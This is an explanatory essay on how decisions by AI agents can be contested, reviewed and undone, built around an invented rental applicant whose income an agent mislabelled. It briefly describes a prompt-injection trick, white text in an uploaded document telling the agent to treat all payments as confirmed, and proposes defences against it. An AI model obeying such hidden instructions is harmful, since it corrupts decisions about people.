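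The inspector general of the US health department examined a random sample of 250 treatment refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 416,000 of the 3.2 million refusals in 2023 would have been wrong, compared with roughly 306,000 that insurers reversed on appeal. The two groups probably overlap only in part, because some appeals succeed when a doctor sends documents that the insurer didn't have at first. Those reversals don't prove that the insurer misjudged the original file.

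The ICO's draft guidance advises deployers to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. Infrequent changes don't show that the system is accurate, however, because most of the people it wrongly refused may have given up.

### Why people don't appeal

Some people never learn that they can ask for a review. Inside Privacy describes an ICO report based on work with more than 30 employers. Many of them said that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. An employer that believes its staff made the decision has no reason to tell a rejected candidate about her right to human intervention.

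Knowing about the right may not be enough. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) draws on interviews about land ownership near Chennai, India, and affordable housing around Boston. The interviews show what it takes to challenge a public authority, although no algorithms made these decisions. Near Chennai, members of the Irula, an indigenous community, were applying for the free land deeds they needed to build a house. The process took years, and coordinators and a lawyer from a non-governmental organisation helped them.

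The study concludes that clear information is necessary but not enough. Lawyers, case managers and the communities themselves do much of the work that makes a challenge possible. The study calls this "accompaniment", a term from community health for staying with someone until she considers the task finished. The interviews suggest that a link to an appeal form would not help everyone equally, and that an office that uses agents to decide more claims may also need to fund more advisers. They can't show how many people abandon a good case.

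The deployer can also discourage a challenge. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, cites research on dozens of disputes over AI systems, in which operators sometimes denied responsibility, withheld information or delayed. He argues that groups such as trade unions can often sustain a challenge better than individuals because they have more money and information. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) draws on interviews about the detection of illegal holiday lets. It found that people's ability to contest a decision depends on their dealings with officials and third parties.

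### When an explanation puts people off

Explaining a decision can make people less inclined to challenge it, even though explanations are meant to help them do so. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, gives the results of a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

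On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after an explanation of the process and to 4.33 after an explanation of the outcome. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling of being treated with respect.

The release presents higher trust as a benefit, and it may be one if a court's rulings are sound, because people who understand why they lost can avoid a hopeless appeal. But the reported figures don't separate participants with good grounds for appeal from those without, so they can't show whether the explanations discouraged mainly people with weak grounds. It is concerning that a general account of how an AI system works, which can't reveal a mistake in one person's case, reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly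 as much as the explanation of the outcome did (0.93).

Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and its reviewers always decide appeals correctly. The invented figures below show how two explanations could both reduce the number of appeals.

| | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Total appeals | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
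| No explanation | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 500 | 100 |
| Reassuring general explanation | 80 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 400 | 120 |
| Explanation that identifies the deciding facts | 140 of 200 | 200 of 800 | 340 | 60 |

Either kind of explanation would save the office work, but only the last one leaves fewer mistakes. To find out which kind it is using, the office would need to give different explanations to randomly chosen groups and check a sample of files from each group, including those of people who didn't appeal. The participants in Dublin's study had nothing at stake, so people who have lost a benefit may react differently.

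In Yurrita Semperena's experiments, explanations and appeal routes made automated decisions seem fairer to participants. One study found that human oversight had no clear effect on perceived fairness, but a later one found that human intervention improved it. People have good reason to want a process that feels fair, but a deployer can't use perceived fairness as evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes.

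### Can the reviewer disagree with the agent?

When Mara does appeal, the reviewer opens a file that already contains an answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the effect of a ready-made answer on 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

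Replacing the agent with a colleague might not make review more effective, because a reviewer may find it just as hard to disagree with a colleague's refusal. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert.

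One remedy is for the reviewer to reach her own view before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Reviewers who work this way may therefore reject some good advice as well as some bad. This tradeoff is easier to accept on appeal, where the affected person has already given a reason to doubt the first answer. Mara's reviewer could add up her income from the unlabelled bank statement before looking at the agent's total.

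Reviewing a long run could take hours. In the closest evidence available, the Who&When experts spent 27 minutes on each failed run, and the runs averaged 22 steps. At that pace, a run of 156 steps, the average in LongRCA Bench, would take more than three hours. A benefits office that handled 1,000 appeals a year involving runs of that length would need about 3,200 hours of review, or roughly two full-time employees.

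Even a careful reader may not find the mistake, because the annotators of those longer runs often disagreed. A reviewer's task is also harder than theirs, because she doesn't know in advance that there is a mistake.

The reviewer doesn't have to read the whole run to correct a decision, though. Mara has already identified the missing payment, so the reviewer can check that entry and write to the client. This takes a few minutes, plus the wait for a reply. The reviewer would need to read the full run if Mara couldn't tell what went wrong, or if the landlord wanted to know whether the agent had made the same mistake with other applicants.

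### Should an AI system hear the appeal?

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they are cheap enough to check every refusal, including the ones that nobody appeals. The benefits office in the earlier example found nine mistakes in its sample of 100, which suggests that about 81 of the 900 unappealed refusals are wrong. If an AI reviewer flagged half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones, it would flag about 41 of each. Staff would then open about 80 files and find a mistake in half of them, compared with 9% of files picked at random.

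There is some evidence that AI systems can find errors that people miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticise computer code, and it caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code. It also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and raised fewer false alarms. Bugs are easier to verify than a claim about someone's income, so the result may not apply fully to decisions about benefits or housing.

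Consistency is another advantage, because human decision-makers can differ widely. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum cases, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed but not by precedent, and the opposite was true of the model. The model's approach would help an unpopular claimant with a good legal case, but not one whose hardship the rule's drafters had failed to foresee.

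An AI reviewer can also be consistently wrong, and it may repeat the first system's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to the same questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. So a second model that reads Mara's bank statement might also mistake a regular round payment for a transfer. Using a different company's model reduces this risk but does not remove it.

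Diakopoulos objects to AI referees on broader grounds. He describes a challenge as an argument over facts and norms that AI systems can't settle and shouldn't be asked to. In his example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. She might show that the bank has the wrong figures, or argue that a principle of fair lending should override the bank's policy. Software can help check the figures, but the argument about policy needs someone who has the authority to change the policy and can be held responsible for keeping it.

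This objection is strongest when the person challenges the rule, as Mara would if she argued that a tax return should count as proof of income. It is weaker for a mislabelled payment, where the bank statement resolves most of the dispute. It also applies to many human reviewers, since an employee who is only allowed to check whether staff followed the €2,500 rule can't answer Mara's challenge to the rule either. She would need to reach the landlord himself, or a court.

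*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* cites research by Lyons and colleagues, who found that people wanted human review because it seemed to offer more room for dialogue and influence. Talking to a reviewer could bring out a fact that neither Mara nor the agent thought to mention, such as a second client who also pays her every month.

An answer from another AI system would not satisfy a person's right to human intervention under the GDPR or the UK rules, although a deployer may use AI to look for mistakes before anyone complains. Colorado's August draft goes further and would bar automated decision technology from assisting in the human review. The statute excludes tools that people use solely to organise or summarise information for human review, so a reviewer could probably still use software to sort Mara's 212 bank entries. But a tool that flagged the €700 as probable income would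 be classifying it, so the draft rule would probably forbid it. This would stop the reviewer from simply deferring to a second system, but it would also make the wrong label harder to find.

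## How could agents be built so that their decisions can be contested and undone?

A reviewer can check Mara's €700 in a few minutes, but only if the landlord still has the bank entry, the label and the list of emails the agent sent. If she wins, he also has to withdraw the refusal from every place the agent put it. He can't arrange any of this after she complains, so the agent's builders have to prepare for complaints before it handles its first application.

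### Contestability by design

Writing about automated decisions in general, Almada (2019) argued in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* that the GDPR's right to human intervention is of little use if the reviewer cannot inspect or correct the system's work. Almada therefore read that right together with the GDPR's duty to build data protection into systems from the start, and called for contestability by design.

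In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) drew five features of a contestable system from earlier research: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. They added six practices for developers, such as quality checks after deployment and oversight by third parties.

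In a later study, they applied this framework to camera-equipped cars that drive through a city. They made a film about an imaginary contestable version and discussed it with 17 civil servants who work with AI in a large European city. The civil servants raised problems that better software doesn't solve, including who speaks for residents and whether the city has enough skilled staff. The contestable car existed only in the film, so the study can't show whether residents would use its features.

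Moreira and colleagues turned contestability into a number, the Contestability Assessment Score. A deployer fills in a questionnaire on eight properties of its system and calculates

score = Σₚ λₚ · *s*ₚ / *s*ₚᵐᵃˣ

where *s*ₚ is the number of points for property *p*, *s*ₚᵐᵃˣ is the most it can earn, and λₚ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Moreira and colleagues scored three unnamed systems themselves: a hospital's X-ray tool, a bank's credit-scoring model and a news recommender. None of them is an agent.

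| Property | Weight | X-ray tool | Credit scoring | News recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Who may contest | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Response to feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
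| Ease of contesting | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Published score | | 0.551 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The published scores for the credit model and the news recommender appear to contain arithmetic errors. With the stated weights, their points add up to 0.51 and 0.38 respectively. The order of the three systems stays the same, but the gap between the X-ray tool and the credit model shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04. A gap that small means little because, as Moreira and colleagues acknowledge, the scores rest on subjective judgements.

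The weights are a bigger problem. Suppose a landlord uses fully transparent rules, shares complete logs, has safeguards and an independent audit, and gets top marks for his explanations. But he hears no complaints and never corrects a decision. He scores nothing for who may contest, response to feedback or ease of contesting, and his total is still

0.30 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.71

This score is higher than that of any of the three examples, even though nobody can contest the system's decisions. A deployer can still use the questionnaire as a checklist, since its questions about costs, languages and deadlines are practical. A regulator that wanted a pass mark would also have to set a minimum score for each property.

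The questionnaire also omits two things that matter for agents. None of the scored questions covers the ability to challenge intermediate data, such as the label on Mara's €700, although Moreira and colleagues include it in their longer list of criteria. The questionnaire also doesn't cover whether the deployer can reverse what the system has already done elsewhere.

### Mara's dispute as claims and attacks

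A challenge needs a way to decide who is right. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, propose treating the challenge as a dialogue in which the affected person and the deployer's representative take turns presenting arguments. The representative must both explain the decision and justify it against agreed standards. In their example, a bank that refused a loan explains that it considered the applicant's age. To justify the refusal under anti-discrimination law, it must also show how age fits its policy, for instance because the loan has to end before she retires.

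The proposal draws on formal argumentation, a field that grew out of a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. One writes down the claims and records which claims attack which others. Mara's dispute might look like this:

- **A:** The landlord should refuse Mara, because he asked everyone who pays her and could confirm only €2,000.
- **B:** He never asked her client, who pays her €700 a month. *(attacks A)*
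- **C:** The €700 is a transfer between her own accounts, so there was nobody to ask. *(attacks B)*
- **D:** The bank's data name the client as the payer. *(attacks C)*
- **E:** The landlord should accept Mara, because he has confirmed €2,700.
- **F:** The client has not yet confirmed the €700. *(attacks E)*

The most cautious of Dung's methods accepts every claim that has no remaining attackers, rejects every claim that an accepted claim attacks, and repeats until nothing changes. Nothing attacks D or F, so the method accepts both and rejects C and E. Rejecting C leaves B with no remaining attackers, so the method accepts B and rejects A, which B attacks.

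The landlord no longer has grounds to refuse Mara (A) but does not yet have grounds to accept her (E), so he should reopen the case and write to the client. If the client confirms the payments, that new claim defeats F, and the landlord has grounds to accept her.

Dignum and colleagues also rank arguments by what supports them. The weakest is a bare assertion, such as "your application should fail". The other side can dispute it by asserting the opposite, which amounts to asking why. Stronger arguments derive one claim from others, and the strongest rest on the inputs that the system used, although these can be wrong too. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough reply, and the appeal succeeds if that side is the deployer.

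This ranking should change for agents, because an agent produces some of its own inputs. In Mara's run, the label from step 3 was an input to every later step, so the landlord could present it as one of the strongest arguments. Only records from outside the agent, such as the bank's data or the mail server's list, should have that rank. The landlord should have to defend the agent's labels, because they are conclusions.

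The method does not settle Mara's objection to the rule. The landlord claims that only a payer's written confirmation counts, and Mara claims that a tax return is equally good. Each claim attacks the other, so the method accepts neither. Dignum and colleagues note that an outside standard, such as an explicit exception in the rules, can strengthen one argument, but that people can dispute this too. Someone with authority over the rule then has to decide.

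Dignum and colleagues offer a design and report no trial. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built and tested a related system. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines them. One such formula starts from a base strength *b* and compares the combined support *s* with the combined attack *a*:

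strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*)  if *s* is larger

strength = *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*)  otherwise

The claim that Mara's €700 is income starts with a base strength of 0.5. The argument against it, that the €700 is a regular round sum, has a strength of 0.6 and lowers the claim to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Mara then adds a supporting argument with a strength of 0.9, that her client's name appears in the bank's data. Support now exceeds opposition by 0.3, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Mara can see how her evidence changed the result, which she could not see from an ordinary language model's answer.

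But if the model had given her evidence a strength of only 0.5, the claim would have ended at 0.45, and she might have lost. She has no way to show that 0.9 is the right number. Freedman and colleagues tested their system on factual claims, not on decisions about people. For a dispute that a bank record can settle, the version without numbers is safer.

### A misapplied rule and an unjustified one

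The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, discussed decisions by agents in its 2026 *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*. According to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, the paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new obligations. It proposes that banks tell customers about agents, offer human assistance and review, keep meaningful human oversight and make agents' actions traceable.

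Some of this extends the HKMA's existing guidance on generative AI. Mondaq's *HKMA enhanced consumer protection in the use of GenAI by authorized institutions* explains that banks should let customers opt out during early deployment as far as practicable and, where they can't offer this, let customers request review of a decision. More than 60% of the projects in the second round of the HKMA's testing programme for generative AI explored agents, according to the news report *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (卢, 2026). *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the approach, but that smaller banks could find it difficult to govern models.

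Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, sent the HKMA the response that Contestability published in November 2026. The response describes two versions of a loan application by an invented customer, Mei Lau. She earns HKD 24,000 a month in salary and HKD 6,000 a month from a contract for services, and the loan requires a monthly income of HKD 30,000.

In the first version, the bank's agent makes the same mistake as in Mara's case and labels the HKD 6,000 as a transfer between Mei's own accounts. The refusal notice lists the excluded payments, so Mei can explain them. A reviewer compares the statements with her contract, corrects the label and withdraws the reason for the refusal. The bank has still not decided whether to lend. Mara's dispute is at the same point after the first round of claims and attacks.

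In the second version, the agent makes no mistake. The bank has a rule against counting any contract that the client can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's contract requires only 30. She accepts that the agent applied the rule correctly but asks why a short notice period should mean that three regular payments count for nothing. The reviewer has the rule but no documented reason for it. He asks the department responsible, and does not present a plausible reason of his own to Mei as the bank's. The refusal stays in force, and the file lists her objection as unresolved.

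Without this separation, a bank could honestly check the sum and tell Mei that it had reviewed her case and found no error, which would be true but would not answer her question. However, the wording Thornhill suggests to the HKMA contains no deadline, so a bank could leave an objection open indefinitely. Recording it as open at least lets a supervisor count such cases.

Thornhill reports no bank deployment, customer study or measured cost. Nobody has yet run the experiment that the response proposes, in which reviewers would handle the same dispute with ordinary records, with a relevant extract, or with a reviewer explaining the material to the customer.

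Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May, according to The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents*. Under the January version, organisations should limit an agent's powers in advance, set checkpoints where a human must approve its actions, add technical controls, and help users take responsibility. Helping users take responsibility would do little for Mara, because her landlord is the agent's user.

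In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short, with the main risk factors and a confidence score. Short requests would help an employee who faces long logs, but they could also hide an error like Mara's, as any summary can, unless an extra line listed the payments the agent left out.

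### What a contestable agent needs

Put together, these proposals suggest five components. Engineers have built most of them, but rarely tested them on people who were challenging a decision.

| Component | In Mara's case | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | The bank entry, the label, the €2,500 rule and the software versions | Researchers have built recorders and tested them on failed runs, not on appeals |
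| Saved points | Copies of the agent's state before steps 3, 4 and 8 | Tested on research, office and programming tasks |
| Pause | A wait before the refusal and before the database entry | Available in common toolkits, with little evidence on decisions about people |
| Notice | A letter that names the excluded €700 | Proposed, with no trial |
| Reviewer with power to change the result | An employee who can withdraw the refusal | In use, with mixed results |

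#### The decision record

A decision record should let someone outside the team that runs the agent reconstruct the reasons for the decision. In Mara's case, the record would link the refusal to the bank entries, the labels, the rule and the messages sent, and name the versions of the language model and the landlord's instructions. Thornhill would add what happened after the complaint: the objection, the evidence, who had authority to respond, what they decided and what remains open. The Asian Banker reports an IMDA official's view that there is not yet a universal specification for what to record for agents.

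Mara also needs some assurance that nobody edits the record once she complains. A standard technique is to give each entry *r*ₜ a short digital fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code that changes completely if the text changes at all. If the landlord prints the last code in Mara's letter and later alters entry 147, every code from 147 onwards changes, so the last one no longer matches her letter. A matching code proves that the record is the one he had when he wrote to her, but not that its entries were true.

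The landlord can reduce the privacy risk of such detailed records by keeping only what could matter to a challenge. If nine of Mara's 212 bank items are incoming payments, he can delete the other 203, which have no bearing on her income.

The landlord should still keep all nine, even the small ones. Suppose an applicant is €500 short and the agent has wrongly excluded two payments of €300. The result would change only if both were counted, so the letter should mention both, and the landlord needs the full list to work this out. He can store it separately, let only the reviewer open it, and delete it once the time for a challenge has passed.

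Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep such records from the person. Dignum and colleagues assume that nobody outside can see how the system works, and their dialogue still functions because it concerns inputs, results and standards. In Thornhill's first version, neither Mei nor the reviewer needs to know how the model works internally. A version number shows only which model the landlord used. Secrecy matters more when the dispute is about a formula that is the deployer's product, as with a credit score.

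#### Saved points

LangGraph, an open-source toolkit for building agents, can already save an agent's state after each step and resume from an earlier one. But a replay also needs the original model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by the time Mara complains. A landlord can ask for a contract that keeps old versions available for as long as applicants can challenge a decision.

#### The pause

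LangGraph can also stop a run until a person approves the next action. Whether this is worth the money depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the person notices. Suppose each check costs €10 of staff time, 5% of the agent's refusals are wrong, and the employee catches 60% of those. One check prevents 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 wrong refusals on average, so preventing one costs

€10 / 0.03 ≈ €333

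A €10 check is cheap for a decision about a home or a disability benefit but expensive for one about a shop's loyalty card. However, the landlord pays for the check while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong decision, so the landlord will check too rarely if the choice is left to him.

Delay also causes problems. If the landlord held the flat open for a week after each of 19 refusals, it would stand empty for months and the successful applicant would have to live somewhere else. Before he decides, he could instead write to all applicants on the same day, list the payments he intends to leave out, and give them two days to respond. Staff would need to spend time only on those who object. The entry in the tenant database can wait much longer because nobody needs it urgently. Holding it back for 30 days would give Mara time to object before any other landlord saw it.

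While an agent's decision is paused for human review, the affected person should keep what she already has. If a benefits agent stops a payment and then waits for a human, it harms the recipient before anyone reviews the decision, as Uber's suspended drivers found. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, because a recipient may have nothing to live on while she waits.

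#### The notice

Thornhill argues that a person should not have to diagnose an agent's hidden error before complaining. The notice should therefore name the action, the fact or rule that decided it, and a human who will take questions and evidence. The letter to Mara about the excluded €700 meets this standard.

Deployers may object that precise notices teach people to cheat. An applicant who learns that the landlord counts regular payments from clients could ask a friend to send her €700 a month. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a large field experiment in Kenya in which people changed how they used their phones when they could earn money by doing so. When people knew the decision rules, rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate worked better than ordinary ones.

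The risk therefore depends on what the notice reveals. If the landlord writes "We need your client to confirm €700 a month", an honest applicant can supply the evidence and the landlord can check it. Adding "Our software distrusts round amounts" wouldn't help an honest applicant, but a cheat would learn to ask for €703. The landlord can leave that out and still name the payment. Moreira and colleagues would have him openly explain the limits of a challenge, including anything he withholds to prevent fraud.

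Agents also allow a new form of cheating, in which someone hides an instruction in a document they upload, such as white text telling the agent to treat all payments as confirmed. A precise notice adds little to this danger, because the trick requires no inside knowledge. The better defence is to have ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions in documents, check whether a confirmation has arrived.

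#### The reviewer

Reviewers need enough authority to change the result, and evidence suggests they should look at the source material before they read the agent's answer. Thornhill adds that a reviewer may have authority over some things and not others. For example, an employee may be allowed to correct a label and withdraw a refusal but not to change the €2,500 rule. If Mara objects to the rule, the employee should record her objection, pass it to the landlord, and tell her he has done so.

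### Reversing a decision and undoing its effects

Suppose the reviewer corrects the label, the client confirms the €700 and the landlord withdraws the refusal. Mara has won, but the effects of the agent's run remain.

Database engineers have dealt with similar problems since the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, considered long jobs that consist of several smaller transactions, each of which takes effect at once. Every transaction *T* comes with a compensating transaction *C*, which the engineer writes in advance. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

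*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

A compensation undoes what an action was meant to do but need not restore the world to how it was. An airline can cancel a reservation and release the seat, but it can't bring back a passenger who saw a full plane and booked elsewhere. Restoring an old copy of all the data would be worse, because it would also erase the changes other people made in the meantime. If the operator of the tenant database went back to the version from before Mara's refusal, it would lose every correct entry made since.

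Mara's landlord would need the following compensations:

| What happened | What the landlord can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote to Mara's employer | Write again to explain | The employer knows she is looking for a flat |
| It refused her application | Withdraw the refusal and reopen the case | She may already have taken a worse flat |
| It entered the refusal in the database | Have the entry deleted and tell the landlords who read it | Their own refusals stand |
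| The landlord let the flat to someone else | Offer her the next suitable flat | She has lost this one |

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *GoEX*, a prototype that runs the actions a model proposes on databases, files and web services. A person judges each action after seeing its result and can undo it. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the prototype limits the possible damage by restricting what the model can access. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied compensating transactions to teams of agents that plan trips and events.

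The best test results for undoing agents' actions come from agents that operate computer systems. *STRATUS* (2025) is a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud software. If a repair makes things worse, one of the agents undoes it and the team tries something else. On two sets of test problems, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents. Undoing worked well partly because software can return to an earlier state and the agents could measure whether a repair had helped. Mara's employer has no such measurement, and nobody appears to have tested undo on an agent that makes decisions about people.

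The saga pattern still suggests that, before deployment, someone should mark each tool the agent can use as reversible, compensable or final, and arrange the work so that the final actions come last. Mara's landlord, for example, had no reason to enter the refusal in the database on the day he made it. An agent that encounters an unmarked tool should stop and ask.

### Errors that stay in an agent's memory

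If the agent keeps a note that Mara's €700 is a transfer, the error can carry over into her next application. It might also save a general lesson, such as "regular round amounts are transfers", and use it against the next freelancer.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task resembles one in memory, the agent tends to produce a similar output. If the stored run contained an error, the agent can repeat it and store the result, which reinforces the error. Controlling which runs the agent stored and deleting unhelpful ones limited this, but someone has to notice that a run was bad. A successful appeal is good evidence of that, so deployers should pass appeal results to whoever manages the memory.

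Deleting the note about Mara won't remove the general lesson, which doesn't mention her name. The landlord could find that lesson only if the agent saved, with every note, a list of the runs and notes it came from. He could then trace and review everything derived from Mara's run. He shouldn't delete it all automatically, because the lesson about round amounts may also rest on 40 cases in which it was right.

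A correction is even harder if the vendor has used Mara's run to train the model, because the model doesn't store the error as a separate entry that anyone can delete. Vendors can avoid this by keeping runs out of the training data until the deadline for a challenge has passed.

### The duty to correct data and tell others

European law requires part of this repair. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed. The label on Mara's €700 is plainly inaccurate. The database entry is also inaccurate if it reads "refused, income too low", because the reason is wrong. If it reads only "refused", it was true when the agent wrote it, but Mara can argue that it is incomplete without a note that the landlord withdrew the refusal, or that nobody has a reason to keep it any longer.

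If she disputes the entry's accuracy, Article 18 lets her demand that the operator restrict its use until the operator has checked it. This may matter more than the correction to someone looking for a home, because it should stop other landlords from seeing the entry in the meantime.

Under Article 19, anyone who corrects or erases personal data must tell each recipient they disclosed it to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. They must also name those recipients if the person the data describes asks. The landlord therefore tells the database operator, and the operator tells the landlords who looked Mara up. An agent's deployer can do this only with a list of everyone the agent sent data to, which is another reason to keep a decision record. Having the list also makes it harder to claim disproportionate effort, since software can send 30 notices as easily as one.

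The United States has a similar rule for companies that sell reports on tenants. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person can dispute an item in her report, and the company generally has 30 days to investigate. If the company deletes the item, she can have it notify anyone who received a report in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for a job, but she has to name the recipients herself.

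Neither law requires recipients to reconsider decisions they have already made. A second landlord who refused Mara because of the entry has to stop relying on it once he learns that it was wrong, but Article 19 doesn't oblige him to reopen his decision. She has to challenge that refusal separately, and she may not know to do so unless he told her in his letter that the database influenced it. A deployer could help by sending her the list of recipients before she asks.

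### When only money is left

Some effects have no compensating action. The landlord can't evict the new tenant to correct his software's mistake, and nobody can give Mara back the months she spent looking. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles her to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness, but that a breach alone is not enough. Mara has to prove that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it.

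Her losses from the database entry are a matter of probability. Suppose landlords accept one in 20 similar applicants without an entry and one in 200 with one, and Mara applies for 12 flats while the entry stands. If the decisions are independent, her chance of getting at least one flat is

without the entry: 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

with the entry: 1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 0.06

The entry lowered her chance of getting a flat at a normal rent by about 40 percentage points. If such a flat would have saved her €3,000, the lost chance was worth about €1,200. Courts in some countries, such as France, award damages for a lost chance. Courts in others ask whether she would probably have got a flat. She would lose there because her chance without the error was only 46%, even though the error cut it by nearly nine-tenths.

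A 30-day wait before the agent wrote to a shared database would have been worth more to Mara than the compensation. But few people would sue over €1,200, so a deployer that considers only its legal risk has little reason to pay for such a wait.
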